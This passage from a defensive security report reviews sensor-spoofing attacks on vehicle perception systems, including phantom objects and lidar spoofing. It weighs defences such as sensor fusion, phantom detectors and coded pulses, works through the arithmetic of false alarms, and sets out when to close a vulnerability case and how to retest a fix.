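An attacker can also make the sensors agree on a false object. In their review, Khan and colleagues argue that fusion gives attackers a new target, because a false object that appears in two sensors can look more credible than one in a single sensor. They inserted a picture of a pedestrian into a recorded camera image and a matching cluster of points into the lidar data. The recognition model detected a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) extended this kind of test to 400 recorded scenes and reported a success rate of 85.5%.

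Both tests emulated the data that an attack would produce. On a road, the attacker would have to aim two devices at a moving car and synchronise them to within tens of milliseconds, and the infrared filters in car cameras would weaken the projected image. Another weakness of the review's own example is that it used PointPillars, a model the review elsewhere lists among methods that process only lidar data. Without a run using the false points alone, it is unclear how much the false picture contributed.

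The review's criticism of untested defences is better supported. Khan and colleagues counted 16 studies that offered fusion as a defence, and found that researchers often recommended it without testing it against the attack they had just demonstrated. Only seven studies examined attacks on fusion systems, and some of those attacks needed to manipulate only one sensor.

Fusion is still useful because it can force an attacker to use and coordinate more equipment. However, it is usually a mitigation, and a supplier who relies on it should show that the specific fusion software stops the specific attack. A car that already has a second suitable sensor can get better fusion rules in an update. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these rules estimate each sensor's current reliability, check whether the sensors agree, and hand over safely when one is badly degraded.

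### Retraining a model or adding another

Developers can add attacked images to a model's training data, which is known as adversarial training. The update needs no new hardware, but training takes a lot of computing power. Zhou and colleagues note that the model can still fail against new attack methods.

Developers can also leave the recognition model as it is and add another to check its results. Nassi and colleagues built such a phantom detector, called GhostBusters, for road signs. It consists of four small networks:

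- The light network checks whether the sign is unusually bright.
- The context network looks only at the surroundings and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface network looks for textures such as bricks or leaves showing through the sign.
- The depth network compares successive frames to see whether the scene shifts as a three-dimensional scene should.

A fifth network combines their results. On the test data, the detector caught 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real signs. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%. The detector needed about 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a graphics card, so a car with spare computing power could probably get it as an update.

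The researchers also attacked the detector with eight methods that used full knowledge of its networks. The combined detector was far more accurate under attack than any of the four networks alone. This is better evidence than most defences have. The physical limits on a projector also help the defence, because an attacker who chooses a smooth wall to avoid a brick texture may have to put the sign in an implausible place.

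But the test data was narrow. The researchers filmed real signs on city streets at night and projected the phantoms onto nine surfaces. The doctored advertisement that stopped the Tesla was on a television screen, which may look quite different from a projection. Neighbouring frames from the same drives may also have been split between the training and test data, which would make the results look better than they would be on a new road. The detector only classifies signs, so its results are weak evidence about projected pedestrians.

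For stereo cameras, Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective against repeating patterns and proposed using the similarity scores that the matching software already calculates. If several candidate matches score about equally, the depth is uncertain and the software can suppress it. This needs no extra sensor and could be delivered as an update if the supplier controls the matching software. However, fences and shutters also have repeating patterns, and suppressing the depth value leaves the car without a depth for an object that may be real. An attacker who knows about the check would look for a pattern that gives the wrong match a clearly better score, so the supplier should also test the check against such patterns.

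Cleaning the image before the model processes it can have side effects. In the scratched-lens study, two defences left roughly 30% to 45% of the false depth shift in daylight and required a lot of extra processing. One image-enhancement method changed the estimated depth by 7.8% even without an attack, and another increased the remaining shift at night from 32.4% to 37.8%.

| Defence | Measured result | Tested against an attacker who knows it? | Available to products already sold? |
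|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom detector (Nassi and colleagues) | Caught 99.4% of phantoms and rejected no real signs in the test data | Yes, with eight methods | Probably, as an update |
| Coded lidar pulses (*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC*) | Protected 73% of measurements, compared with 0% without the code | No. The design allows for one, but the test used a standard attack | No |
| PULSAR-Net (*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds*) | Recovered 92% of hidden vehicles when stationary and 73% when moving | Partly, with varied pulse timing in simulation | Probably not, without the full light record |

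### False alarms and real pedestrians

A false alarm from a phantom detector means that the detector has called a real object fake. Even a low error rate produces many of these, because a camera takes so many pictures. At 30 frames a second, with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per frame:

30 × 3,600 × 0.001 = 108 false alarms an hour

The calculation assumes that the detector judges one object in every frame. If objects are in view only a tenth of the time, the detector would make about 11 errors an hour, which is still far too many if the car ignores a real object each time.

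A test result of zero false alarms does not settle the matter either. The phantom detector's test set contained 5,108 images. Even if every one had shown a real sign, and the images had been independent, zero errors could only establish with 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 0.06%:

3 ÷ 5,108 ≈ 0.06%

That would still allow up to about 63 false alarms an hour with a sign constantly in view. The true rate may be much lower, but this test is too small to show it.

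The car could wait for the detector to reject an object in several consecutive frames. Three errors in a row would occur about once in 9,000 hours of driving if errors were independent, but errors in neighbouring frames are not, so the improvement would be much smaller. Waiting for three frames also takes a tenth of a second.

Ignoring a real pedestrian is much worse than braking for a phantom, because it may kill someone, whereas braking for a phantom frightens the passengers and means the driver behind may hit the car. If ignoring a real pedestrian were 1,000 times as harmful (an invented ratio), the car should ignore a detected person only if the chance that the person is real is below 1 in 1,001.

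Phantoms are also very rare, which makes that standard hard to reach. Imagine that a fleet meets 100,000 real pedestrians for every phantom, and that its detector catches 99.4% of phantoms and wrongly rejects 0.1% of real people:

real pedestrians rejected: 100,000 × 0.001 = 100

phantoms rejected: 1 × 0.994 ≈ 1

About 99% of the objects the detector labeled fake would be real people, so a maker cannot simply filter out anything suspicious. For the same reason, the "better safe than sorry" policy that Nassi and colleagues suspected at Tesla is reasonable for pedestrians.

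The car can still use a suspicious result to trigger a milder response. It could slow down gently, give more weight to another sensor, or warn the driver while it keeps tracking the object. An attacker could then still slow the car, but would find it harder to force a sudden stop. The maker can filter speed-limit sign readings more strictly, because the car can fall back on the limit in its map.

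### Restricting or replacing the product

If no technical defence is ready, a company can limit where and how the machine operates. It might lower the maximum speed, switch off a feature at night, or keep driverless taxis away from a site. This is often the quickest option for products already sold, but customers lose something they paid for and the weakness remains.

A machine can apply restrictions automatically. Tsai and colleagues describe a design in which a verified fallback module takes over when a detector finds the main module behaving abnormally. They tested their methods on a small experimental vehicle, using attacks that included blinding its depth camera. Blinding is relatively easy to notice, but a spoofed object may look normal and never trigger the fallback. If the detector has a poor model of normal behaviour, it will raise false alarms or miss attacks.

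The fallback may also help an attacker. If a driverless taxi always stops when it detects possible spoofing, someone can block a street by triggering that detection. A safer fallback is for the taxi to continue slowly to a suitable place to stop, provided the remaining sensors are good enough.

Replacing the hardware is the last resort and the most expensive fix. It makes sense when the flaw is in a circuit that software cannot change and the possible harm is serious, as with an accelerometer that helps keep a large drone stable. It would rarely be worth the cost for a fitness tracker. The new part has to resist the attack in its final housing. A new camera or lidar may also produce slightly different data, so the developer may have to retrain the recognition model.

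### When to close a case

A company has good grounds to close a case in one of three ways.

A case can be closed as fixed if the flaw has been removed and the attack no longer works, even when it is modified to get past the fix. The case closes only for product versions that have the fix. If a chip maker improves the filter in next year's accelerometers, for example, the case stays open for the chips already in phones.

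It can close the case with a mitigation if it states the remaining risk. "Improved resistance to spoofing" is too vague. For the coded lidar pulses, a useful statement would be that 27% of measurements still failed in an indoor test at 40 metres, and that nobody had tested relayed pulses. The statement should also include which users are exposed and what they can do.

Finally, the company can accept the risk. Sometimes it has little choice. No mitigation existed, for example, for the false aircraft in the collision-avoidance system. A named person with the authority to accept the risk should record the reasons, the evidence and a date for reviewing the decision. The company should reopen the case earlier if someone uses the attack outside a laboratory, if the equipment for the attack becomes much cheaper, or if another company builds the component into a more dangerous machine.

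Refusing to pay a bounty does not justify closing a case, and neither does an untested claim that another sensor will catch the error. A few failed attacks are also weak evidence for closing it. To show with 95% confidence that an attack's success rate is below 1%, a company needs about 300 independent attempts without a success.

### How to retest

The people who retest a product should preferably not be the ones who designed the fix, because designers tend to test the cases they had in mind. A reasonable procedure has seven steps:

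1. Repeat the original attack on the old version. If it no longer works there, the set-up has changed, and a failure against the new version proves nothing.
2. Run the same attack on the new version, with the same speeds, distances and lighting, and record every stage up to the brakes or steering.
3. Vary the attack. For a phantom, change its size, position, brightness and duration, and show it on a screen as well as with a projector.
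4. Give the testers a full description of the defence and time to defeat it.
5. Try other ways to cause the same error. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used mirrors to add and remove objects in a lidar's view. A mirror reflects the lidar's own pulses, so a coded pulse would not expose the trick. If the fix relies on fusion, attack both sensors at once.
6. Test normal driving without an attack. Include real objects that look fake, such as a pedestrian in front of a poster or a new, very reflective sign, and count how often the product ignores them.
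7. Repeat the tests on each hardware version that will receive the fix, and keep them for later software updates, since retraining can bring an old flaw back.

The sixth step needs far more data than the others because the errors are rare and serious. The company can run the new software on recordings from its fleet, or run it in cars on the road without letting it control them and compare its decisions with those of the existing software. Neither method puts anyone at additional risk.

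Companies should carry out the seventh step even when a fix consists only of software, because the fix may work less well with a different model of lidar. In simulated tests, PULSAR-Net correctly restored 89.9% of the points in an attacked scene when its training data and the scene came from the same model of lidar, but only 58.8% when they came from different models.
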